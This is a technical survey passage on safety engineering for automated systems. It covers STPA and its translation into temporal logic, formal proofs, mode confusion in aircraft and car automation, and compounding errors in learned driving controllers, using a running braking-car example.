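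The procedure starts from the system's safe behaviour, disturbs one command at a time and checks whether the system can reach a forbidden state. A command can be disturbed in six ways: it never happens, happens when it should not, starts too early or too late, or ends too early or too late. Asare and colleagues build all six from two operations, one that removes a command and one that allows it wherever it is physically possible. A command that stops halfway is therefore treated as if it never took effect. This works better for a door, which is either closed or not, than for a car, which has already lost some speed when the braking stops.

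They tried the method on the HTV, an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station, where the crew catches it with a robotic arm. Another team had already analysed the capture by hand with STPA. The formal description, which had 192 states, led to the same hazards and to a scenario that the manual analysis had left out, in which the Japanese ground station has enabled emergency separation but the command to separate has no effect. It also corrected an entry in the manual table, which listed the crew letting the HTV drift before the ground station has enabled separation as a cause of the HTV floating away. The mistake actually leaves the spacecraft unable to separate in an emergency.

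Asare and colleagues knew the manual results beforehand, so the test was not blind. Engineers still have to write the safety constraints themselves, and the procedure cannot find violations of any they leave out.

### From contexts to temporal logic

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, connected STPA to a model checker. They wrote each requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on a system's behaviour over time. In this logic, G means "at every step", so if c stands for the context and a for the command, the rule against giving the command in that context is G(c → ¬a).

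Their example is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Four variables gave 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 contexts for the command to accelerate. They kept 12, chosen so that every pair of values appears at least once, then reduced these to six using rules about when the system switches off. Rushby's warning about checking only pairs applies here, because the variables for distance, speed and brake pedal alone have 18 combinations, which cannot all appear in 12 contexts. The selection could therefore leave out a hazard that depends on particular values of all three.

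They then built a model of the controller and checked it with NuSMV, a standard model checker. The model satisfied every requirement because, as they explain, they had built it from those same requirements. The result shows that they copied the requirements into the model faithfully, but it provides little evidence about the software in a car. The 197 test cases they generated from the model are more useful for checking that software, because engineers can run them on the real code.

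One of their formulas also shows how a translation can go wrong. It requires the car to accelerate when its speed is below the desired speed, the distance is more than safe, cruise mode is on and the driver is not braking. They present it as a version of requirement SSR1.3, but in their list SSR1.3 forbids acceleration once "a safe distance is reached". This may be only a numbering error. A model checker cannot detect the mismatch either way, because its input does not include the sentence that the formula is supposed to express.

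### Generating the controller

Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, found a deeper problem in the translation rules that Abdulkhaleq and others had proposed. The rule against giving a command too late was

G((c → a) ∧ ¬(c U a)),

where c U a means that the context lasts until the controller gives the command. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that it rejects runs in which the command comes on time. It in fact rejects every run in which the context arises at all, because the first half then demands the command at once, and giving the command makes c U a true, which the second half forbids.

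Their replacement looks at the step when the context begins. With X for "at the next step", it is

(c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)).

A further rule prevents the controller from stopping the command while the context lasts:

G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)).

They also noticed that "not provided" is ambiguous. It could mean that the controller must give the command throughout the context, or only at some point during it. They chose the second, weaker reading. For brakes, that reading would be dangerous because a planner could comply by braking for a single instant. The two rules above prevent this because together they are equivalent to G(c → a).

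Petzold and von Hanxleden also generate a model of the controller directly from the formulas. It has one state for each command, and its transitions enforce the rules. They prove that the model satisfies every rule except those against giving a command too early, which would require the controller to know one step in advance that a context is about to begin.

A cruise control that never accelerates could satisfy all the safety rules, so they extend STPA with "desired control actions". While filling in the table of contexts, the analyst also marks those in which the system needs a command to do its job. For an adaptive cruise control, the program produced a model with four states: no command, stop, accelerate and decelerate. The model closely resembled one that Abdulkhaleq and others had drawn by hand. Developers still had to add calculations, such as the time gap to the car ahead, and someone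 has to remove contradictory requirements before the program runs. Generating the controller saves work and avoids copying errors, but the controller will lack any context that the analysis missed.

### How a proof exposed an assumption about people

A proof can sometimes reveal a missing requirement. Event-B is a modelling language in which engineers start with a simple model and add detail in steps called refinements. At each step, a tool lists what they must prove to show that the detailed model does nothing the simpler one forbids. *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues) combines these steps with an analysis based on STPA in a method called SHARCS, which starts with the purpose of the whole system and derives requirements for one layer of components at a time.

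They applied it to Tokeneer, a system that controls access to a secure room. The top-level requirement is that everyone in the room is authorised:

people in the room ⊆ authorised people.

The first refinement adds a door, and people can enter whenever it is open. The proof that this preserves the requirement failed without the further condition that everyone standing at an open door is authorised.

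The proof worked with that condition, but when the researchers stepped through scenarios, they found that one unauthorised person standing at the door could trap an authorised person inside, because the door would not open. They replaced the condition with a weaker one: when the door is open, somebody is in the room or at least one authorised person is at the door, and that person's presence deters strangers.

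In the revised model, an unauthorised person can try to enter only if the room is empty and no authorised person is at the door. The model therefore excludes a stranger slipping in behind an employee, which is the usual way to get past such a door. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version relies on stronger assumptions about users. The proof puts the assumption in writing, so a security manager can dispute it, but it does not make employees challenge strangers.

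### Joining several controllers

The same research group had earlier studied systems with several controllers. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues examined software that plans missions for unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines surveying the seabed. The vehicles have no collision avoidance of their own, so their safety depends heavily on the plans.

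The first model assumed that every part of the system always had the same information. Three small models replaced it, covering communication between the operator and the planning software, between the software and the ground stations, and between the ground stations and the vehicles. The combined model joins the three by making matching events happen together, and what was proved about each part still holds in it. In the combined model, a vehicle may follow a different plan from the one the software has sent.

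Dghaym and colleagues also corrected a requirement through the modelling. The vehicles on a mission were supposed to have certain minimum capabilities at all times, but this cannot hold if a vehicle can leave its task partway through, so it became a condition for starting. The hazard analysis showed that a plan could lead through a no-go zone, so they added a separate function that checks every plan. Engineers can therefore replace the planning software and keep the check. However, the function does not check the route a vehicle actually takes. Their control structure allows a vehicle to leave its route to avoid an obstacle, and it could then enter a no-go zone even though its plan was approved.

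SafePAM, a method for railways, puts more emphasis on whether assumptions are likely to hold. In *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety using STPA and Promise Theory*, Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel describe each part of a system by its "promises", statements of intended behaviour that may depend on other promises. Experts rate their confidence in each promise from 0 to 1, and a promise can be no more dependable than the conditions it depends on.

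Schaber and colleagues studied a simplified European train control system, in which trackside equipment gives each train permission to travel up to a certain point. The on-board unit guarantees that the train will stop by that point, provided that the brakes are good enough. The brakes are good enough only if the wheels grip the rails, which depends on the state of the track. The on-board unit does not always account for reports of slippery rails when it calculates the braking distance. The researchers concluded that permission to travel is not enough to contain a train and that the trackside system needs extra protection. They also found that position reports can stop if the train loses electrical power, because both instruments that determine its position need power. They had not finished the formal verification when they published.

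They contrast promises with assume-guarantee contracts, in which a condition either holds for everyone or does not. The contrast is fair for basic contracts, but less so for Rushby's graded guarantees or the probabilistic contracts in *ScenicProver*. Engineers could also write the chain from permission to grip as ordinary contracts, like the braking car's assumption of a dry road. SafePAM adds a step in which someone has to ask how far to believe each assumption.

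### A contract for the braking car

For the braking car, take the unsafe control action "the planner does not request braking while the obstacle is within stopping distance". In Thomas's form, this is (planner, not provided, brake request, obstacle within stopping distance). Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the statement that the planner is requesting full braking. The stopping distance is s(v) = 0.7v + v²/12. The request has to last as long as the danger does, so the requirement is

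G(d ≤ s(v) → b).

The planner cannot meet this requirement alone, because it does not know d. It knows only r, the distance that the camera module reports. The requirement therefore has to be split between the two components:

| Component | Guarantee | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Camera module | G(d ≤ 60 → r ≤ d) | It reports every obstacle within 60 m and never overstates the distance |
| Planner | G(r ≤ s(v) → b) | It requests braking whenever the reported distance is within the stopping distance |

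The camera module still assumes a clear view, and the car as a whole assumes a speed of at most 22 m/s. Suppose d ≤ s(v). At 22 m/s or less, s(v) is at most 55.7 m, so the obstacle is within 60 m. The camera module's guarantee then gives r ≤ d, so r ≤ s(v), and the planner requests braking. As usual in contract composition, one component's guarantee serves as the other's assumption.

The derivation produced a requirement that the earlier contracts lacked. The earlier planner braked at every report, so distance errors did not matter. This planner may wait until braking is necessary, which causes fewer needless stops. But if the camera module placed a van 10 m too far away, the car would hit it at about 11 m/s.

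### Testing the derived contract

The formula has a flaw that a model checker would not find, because the flaw is in the requirement. Suppose the planner runs every 0.05 s, during which the car travels 1.1 m. At one step the van is just beyond the stopping distance, so the formula requires nothing. At the next step it is 1.1 m too close, and the planner requests braking immediately. The formula is true at every step, yet the car hits the van at about 3.6 m/s (13 km/h). Adding the distance covered in one step, 0.05v, to s(v) in both the requirement and the planner's guarantee fixes this. At 22 m/s the planner then starts to brake at 56.8 m, still within the camera module's range.

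The result also depends on what the control structure includes. If the model contains only the camera module and the planner, a model checker would confirm the requirement, and nothing in the model would indicate that the brake pedal is missing. If engineers add the pedal and the rule that touching it cancels automatic braking, the model checker finds a violation in which a van is ahead, a foot is on the pedal and there is no brake request.

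The formula also allows a planner that brakes all the time. To rule that out, the analysts need a second hazard. If they choose "a vehicle behind runs into the car", a van ahead and a lorry close behind make both braking and not braking hazardous. Thomas's check would flag this conflict, just as it flags the fire on the moving train. But if the analysts list only the hazard of getting too close to an obstacle ahead, the model has no variable for the lorry and the model checker reports success.

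A successful check shows that the listed unsafe control actions cannot occur in the model. Analysts must still judge whether the hazards, control structure and variables are complete, as they do in informal STPA.

### Automating the translation

Newer tools use language models to do some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that completes parts of an STPA analysis, and reports high accuracy on real analyses by engineers and researchers. This could save a lot of time, but if accuracy means agreement with the human analysts, it cannot show whether the software would find a hazard they missed.

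*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) addresses a narrower task that a program can check more strictly. A language model translates a task description into a temporal logic formula, and a conventional program tests whether every run the formula allows satisfies a given safety constraint. If a run violates the constraint, the program returns it as a counterexample to guide a correction. This method could catch a formula that lets the braking car's planner release the brakes too soon, but only if someone had already written the constraint against it formally.

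The most important error rate for a safety argument is how often a formula differs in meaning from the analyst's sentence. Experts make such mistakes too, as the faulty rule for late commands shows. As a simple precaution, a program could generate a few runs that satisfy each formula and show them to the analyst. For the late-command rule, the context could not have arisen in any of these runs, so the mistake would have been obvious.

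The tools themselves also need a hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases reports and an engineer on call. The hazards include an unlogged call to the language model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. The last fits Thomas's structure: (export gate, provided, send report, validation errors unresolved).

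## Mode confusion between people and verified automation

Formal checks compare written descriptions, such as a model of a controller and a requirement. The driver of the braking car relies on an unwritten mental model of what the car will do next. If that model is wrong, the car can surprise the driver while meeting its specification. The startled driver, for example, does not expect a light press on the brake pedal to cancel automatic braking.

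### Modes, slips and surprises

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. When a driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, for example, the car slows down if cruise control is off and holds its speed if it is on. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) defines an automation surprise as an automated system behaving differently than its operator expects. A common source of such surprises is mode confusion, in which the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes.

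Mode confusion differs from an ordinary slip. A driver whose foot slides off the pedal had the right intention but failed to carry it out. A driver confused about the mode carries out the intended action, which would be sensible if the car worked as the driver thinks. Telling this driver to be more careful is unlikely to help. People can also be surprised when they know which mode is active, because they misunderstand what it does.

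Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how mode confusion contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had an "open descent" mode, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to hold its speed, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the crew has programmed. One of at least three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines idling.

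### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods first asked pilots of the Boeing 737-300 to describe times when the flight management system, which can fly a programmed route automatically, had surprised them. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. Their answers included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the count does not measure how often such changes happen.

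Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Describe how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent | 7 knew no method that works, and 14 suggested at least one that does not |
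| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 predicted both |
| State the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |

The first mistake could be serious because the autothrottle is still setting take-off thrust below 64 knots. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again.

The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared.

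Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Most of the difficulties arose in unusual situations, which the researchers had chosen to probe weaknesses they already suspected, so the results do not measure error rates on ordinary flights. The pilots also described some of their responses instead of performing them. But the study shows that experienced professionals can have serious gaps in their mental models without knowing it. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

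### Design features that invite confusion

Leveson and others proposed in 1997 that engineers look for the causes of mode confusion in the design itself. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, review this work and later attempts to automate it. The features on the 1997 list include:

- indirect mode changes, which happen without a direct command from the operator
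- inconsistent behaviour, where the same action has different effects at different times
- unintended side effects of an action
- limits on the operator's authority to override the automation
- a lack of appropriate feedback

The Bangalore aircraft had an indirect mode change. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from Leveson's group by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, blames such problems on designers who concentrate on turning inputs into the right outputs and on the computer's internal technical details.

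A model checker can search for many of these features. Bolton and colleagues describe a check of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The pump had three messages to indicate that it was delivering medicine, so the researchers required

G(infusing ↔ the top line shows one of the three messages),

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The check failed, because pressing a function key could replace the message while the medicine was still flowing. A nurse who looked at the pump at that moment might think it had stopped.

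This kind of check takes relatively little work because it needs no model of the nurse. But as Bolton and colleagues point out, a violation does not show that anyone would be confused. An automatic mode change may be harmless if every operator expects it. The analyst has to write down an operator's expectations to find out whether a design conflicts with them.

### Running a mental model beside an autopilot

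Rushby uses a case that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer had documented. Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and the MD-88. In one mission, air traffic control told the crew to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed a limit on the climb, and selected a rate of climb. Near 4,000 feet the captain switched to a mode that climbs at constant airspeed. Three seconds later the autopilot entered a separate levelling-off mode, which disarmed the limit because the new mode would stop the climb. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a dial to climb at about 4,000 feet a minute, which cancelled the levelling-off mode and left no limit on the climb.

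As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude in a simulated flight, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where a real flight could have met other traffic. The captain was mistaken about the cause, because the altitude limit had been armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

In the first of four steps, Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables: its climb mode, which has four possible values, and whether the limit is armed. In the second, he gives the pilot a simpler mental model with one variable, which records whether the climb has a limit. The limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. This model does not include the levelling-off mode.

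A simpler model is not necessarily a wrong one, since people have to leave out detail. The third step is therefore to state when the two descriptions agree:

the pilot expects a limit ↔ (the limit is armed ∨ the autopilot is levelling off),

where ∨ means "or". Finally, a program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") runs both machines together through every possible sequence of events and looks for a state in which this condition is false. It found one in 0.24 seconds.

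| Event | Climb mode | Limit armed? | Does the pilot expect a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms the limit | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The two descriptions still agree in the third row, because the levelling-off mode will stop the climb, but they differ in the last row, which is the aircraft's state in Palmer's case.

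Rushby left out the aircraft's speed, its exact altitude and even the rule that it must approach an altitude before reaching it. Leaving out such constraints only adds possible runs, so if the analysis found no mismatches, restoring the constraints would not create any. But some mismatches it finds might be physically impossible, and an analyst would have to check for this. Rushby also says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot.

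### Repairs that cause new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had found the same problem by examining a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a new mismatch. A pilot who tells the autopilot to hold the present altitude during the climb would disarm the limit without knowing it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but had not reported this problem.

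Rushby changed the design so that holding an altitude only suspends the limit. Murφ then found that a pilot who presses the arming button a second time expects to cancel the limit, but an aircraft that is already levelling off continues to level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button while the aircraft is levelling off, and Murφ found no errors in any of the seven states the system could reach.

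The last repair is weaker than this result suggests. Rushby's new condition blocks the change in both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model, so the two agree only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. A real pilot who pressed it might still expect the aircraft to keep climbing.

Rushby also models a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's expectation at random. To fix this, he adds a light that is on exactly when the limit is armed, and has the pilot look at it before every action. Murφ then finds no mismatch after any of the pilot's actions. The light works for the repaired autopilot but would not have helped with the original, which changed mode only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the dial.

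### How much the driver has to know

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also compared automation with mental models, and then asked how simple a mental model can be without misleading the user. As Bolton and colleagues outline the method, the analyst sorts the automation's states into classes that the user must distinguish, then merges states within each class as far as possible without creating inconsistencies. Two states can share one description only if no sequence of events leads from them to states in different classes. The result specifies what the user has to know and what the interface has to show.

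The braking car's automatic braking has three states, leaving aside the off switch:

| Current state | After the car detects a van | After a brief press of the brake pedal | After the van has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Braking | Ready | Ready |
| Braking | Braking | Standby | Ready |
| Standby | Standby | Standby | Ready |

The driver has to distinguish the states in which the car will brake for a van by itself (ready and braking) from the one in which it will not (standby). The driver also has to distinguish ready from braking, because a brief press of the pedal leaves the car in ready if it was already there, but moves it from braking to standby. A driver who thinks of both states as "on" cannot predict the effect of pressing the pedal.

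Suppose the driver's mental model has only the state "on". The car's state and the driver's belief start as the pair (ready, on). When the car detects the van, the pair becomes (braking, on), and when the driver presses the pedal, it becomes (standby, on). This last pair is a mode confusion, because the driver still believes the system is on when it is in standby. If the dashboard shows the same green symbol in all three states, nothing on it will correct the driver's mistake.

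The press itself causes the change, so a light that the driver checks beforehand does not help. The car has to signal the change afterwards, for example by turning the symbol amber and sounding a tone. If the driver knows what the signal means, the pair (standby, on) becomes (standby, standby) and the mismatch disappears.

In the state machine, this correction is immediate, but a person needs time. Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s when it detects the van 60 m ahead, and the driver immediately presses the pedal lightly, slowing the car at 2 m/s². To stop in time, the driver then has about 1.4 s to hear the tone, understand it and start braking at 6 m/s². A startled driver may well need longer, so the new signal could remove the mismatch from the model without preventing the collision.

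The designers could instead make the car apply the stronger of the two braking requests, the remedy found with STPA for this scenario. If the driver presses the brake during automatic braking, the car then keeps braking and never enters standby, so the driver's one-word model, "on", is correct. Rushby suggests measuring the load a design places on its operator by the size of the simplest adequate mental model. The change removes the hazard and, by that measure, reduces the load from three states to one.

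### Whose mental model?

Engineers cannot observe what an operator is thinking, but Rushby argues that they do not need to know what any particular person thinks. They are looking for error-prone designs, so it is enough to test plausible expectations, such as those a training manual would create. A mismatch is therefore worth taking seriously, because many people may share the expectation that produced it. If the program finds no mismatch, the design will not surprise operators whose expectations match the model, but it may still surprise others. The mental model is thus an assumption about the operator, much like a contract's assumption about the road.

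Asking operators what they think also has limits. Researchers have built mental models from questionnaires, but the pilots in the simulator study were often unaware of what they did not know. Bolton and colleagues also cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to run in their heads, none of which a state machine captures.

Operators also differ from one another. In Sarter and Woods's study, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots preferred one mode for a navigation task soon after take-off, while five of the six trainees preferred another. An operator's knowledge can also decay. Denis Javaux started with a model of everything an operator needs to know and simulated forgetting the rarely used parts. The remaining knowledge was enough for normal flights but led to mode confusion in rare conditions, when a pilot most needs to understand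 the automation.

The automation can change as well. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline used three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports of difficulty entering data, mostly because a format that worked in one version did not work in another. Software updates to cars may cause similar trouble for drivers who learned the previous version. Rushby suggests running pilots' model of the old aircraft beside the new one as a check when they change aircraft types. Carmakers could run the same check before each update.

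Some failures involve no mismatch for this method to find. When describing the aborted take-off, three pilots in the simulator study remembered the autothrottle only when the researchers asked about it, although they had the right knowledge. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not deal with problems of recall or attention. The approach also becomes harder to apply as the automation grows, and Bolton and colleagues describe the models checked so far as fairly simple or abstract.

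### Partly automated cars on the road

Researchers have begun to apply similar checks to cars. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for ambiguities in a specification that could confuse drivers. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one result, so two cars built to it could behave differently. In 52 transitions, the system did not communicate its internal state to the driver effectively. These are potential causes of confusion, and the counts do not measure how many drivers would be misled.

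A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 resembles the pedal example. A Tesla Model 3 left the road at more than 70 miles an hour (113 km/h), ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*; Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*).

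The two accounts need not conflict, because a function can be switched on while a pedal overrides it. A driver who thinks of the function only as "on" or "off" has no concept of that state. But the finding does not establish mode confusion, because the driver may have pressed the wrong pedal, which would be a slip, or may have wanted to blame the car. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know what the driver expected the car to do, which vehicle data do not directly show.

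Cars can also fail to tell drivers that the automation has reached its limits. Condon reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating crashes in which Tesla's system did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. These drivers may know which mode is active but wrongly expect the car to handle the conditions.

That distinction matters for two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while drivers take their hands off the wheel but must still watch the road for hazards. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how two Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB blamed the driver's failure to respond on alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and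 on distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. That finding does not suggest that the driver was mistaken about the mode, so a clearer mode display might not have helped. The NTSB recommended better systems for detecting distracted drivers.

It also found that Ford had not adequately integrated the function that manages speed with the hands-free system. The Philadelphia driver was travelling about 27 miles an hour (43 km/h) over the limit in a work zone. The proof for the imaginary braking car likewise relies on the driver to stay at or below 22 m/s. If the planner did not allow hands-free operation above that speed, the car would enforce part of the assumption itself, but the driver would have another mode change to notice.

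## Learned modules that change each other's inputs

A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data, much as drivers' expectations depend on the cars they know. Suppose the camera module's supplier collects training and test images from cars with the first planner, which brakes fully at every report. On an ordinary approach, such a car stops at least 4.3 m short of a parked van, so the supplier has no images of a van from closer than that. The carmaker then switches to the later planner, which waits until braking is necessary. If the camera module reports exact distances, this planner stops the car from 22 m/s at most 1.1 m short of the van.

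At such close range, the van fills the picture. Suppose the network stops recognising it at 3 m, when the car is still travelling at 4.8 m/s. If the planner brakes only while the camera module reports an obstacle, it releases the brakes and the car hits the van at about 17 km/h. The camera module is unchanged, but the new planner has changed the images it receives.

This is a closed-loop distribution shift, a change in a learned module's inputs caused by the system's own actions. Fog also changes the images, but it would do so whatever the planner did.

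### What a test score covers

A test score is an average over the test inputs, so it can be high even if a network always fails on some rare kind of image. If such images make up 0.1% of the test set and the car's behaviour raises their share to 10%, the error rate can rise from 0.1% to 10% without any change to the network. If no kind of input becomes more than *k* times as common as in the test, the error rate grows by at most a factor of *k*. For inputs missing from the test set, no such *k* exists and the score sets no limit on the errors.

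Most statistical learning theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A learned controller violates this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

### How one mistake leads to others

In imitation learning, engineers train a controller to copy an expert's actions. Let ε be the controller's average error rate per step in the situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes would be εT, or 0.1 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100.

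But a mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered, where the controller may make a mistake at every step. Until its first mistake, the controller encounters the same situations the expert would have, so the probability that it makes any mistake during the run is at most εT, or 0.1. In the worst case, all of this probability falls on the first step, and a run that starts with a mistake has one at all T steps. The expected number of mistakes is then εT × T = εT², which is 10 in this example. If the probability is spread evenly over the run, the same reasoning gives about 5.

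Ross and Bagnell had proved the εT² bound in an earlier paper, and in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T. They and Gordon then proved another upper bound on the controller's extra cost over the expert's. It can be much smaller than εT², but it holds only if the controller's error rate is ε in the situations it brings about itself and an expert who took over after any single mistake would incur an extra cost of at most *u*. The proof starts with a run by the expert and hands it over to the controller one step at a time. Each handover adds at most *u* to the cost, and only if the controller's action differs from the expert's, so the total extra cost is at most *u*εT. In the example, this bound is 0.3 if *u* = 3.

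If nobody can recover from a mistake, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. A planner that briefly fails to brake 100 m from a van has plenty of time to correct the mistake, but once the car is too close to stop, even a perfect driver cannot prevent the collision.

To meet the condition on the error rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers let the trained controller drive, ask the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and retrain the controller. In a racing game whose track floated in space, a controller trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps. Those laps were very similar and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off the track.

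In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's play had no examples to follow when it was right beside one, and it often got stuck there. A half-trained driving controller could kill someone in real traffic, so engineers would have to collect the missing examples in a simulator or on a closed track.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

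Theoretical results have become more pessimistic for continuous actions, such as steering angles and braking forces. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the learned controller and the expert it imitates are both simple and the system seems benign.

A toy example shows how a good score can hide this. Suppose an expert removes 10% of a car's deviation from the lane centre at every step, while a learned controller has the sign wrong and adds 10%. If the expert's recordings never stray more than 1 mm from the centre, the two controllers' corrections differ by at most 0.2 mm, and an offline test shows almost no error. When the learned controller drives, a deviation of 1 mm grows over 100 steps by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, to almost 14 m.

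Recordings with deviations of 0.5 m would have exposed the mistake, because the corrections would have differed by 10 cm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* likewise shows that plain copying avoids compounding errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth. That result does not cover methods like DAgger, which consult the expert during training.

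*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, collecting more varied data and action chunking. In action chunking, the controller chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before choosing again. The paper also reports that the problem is milder when a controller chooses from a finite list of actions. In 2024, Foster and others showed that in that case a different training objective can be enough to keep performance from worsening as runs get longer.

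Action chunking could create a new hazard in the braking car. If the planner fixes its actions for 0.5 s at a time, the car may travel 11 m before it responds to a new report, but the design has a margin of only 4.3 m. These theorems also describe worst cases, so they do not show how often errors in real vehicles grow this fast.

### Offline and online tests of steering networks

Engineers can test a steering network offline, by comparing its predictions with the correct angles for a fixed set of images, or online, by letting it steer. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq and colleagues, 2021) compares these methods on three publicly available networks in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average error was below 2.5°, and the online test if the car stayed within about 1 m of the lane centre.

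| Network | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Share of scenarios in which the tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In one scenario, every prediction was within 1° of the correct angle, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 m from the lane centre. In the two exceptions, the road was too short for the errors to build up. Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which an offline test would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

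The choice of thresholds may explain some of the disagreement. At 30 km/h, the slowest speed on normal roads in the study, an error of 2.5° takes a car about 1 m off course in 2.7 s. The same error takes a faster car that far in less time, so the offline test was more lenient for faster cars.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, replicated an earlier version of the study and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the offline images came from the path of the simulator's autopilot, whereas the networks followed different paths when they steered, and that averaging the error over a whole scenario could hide a short stretch of bad predictions. They instead examined the images a network received just before it failed, and took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data.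 Most online failures then corresponded to large offline errors, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car.

The two findings are compatible. Offline tests can reveal failures if they include the images that the loop produces on its way to a failure, but Stocco and colleagues obtained those images by letting the networks steer until they failed. Their method therefore still requires an online test, though it helps engineers diagnose failures and improve later test sets.

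### When a better module makes the system worse

Learned modules can affect each other even without a loop. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as an update that improves one module's score but worsens the score of a later module, even after engineers retrain it.

They demonstrated this on a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. The first module estimates disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left and right images, and the system calculates distance as a constant divided by disparity. They replaced a version trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, one car detector's score also fell, from 39.91 to 38.75.

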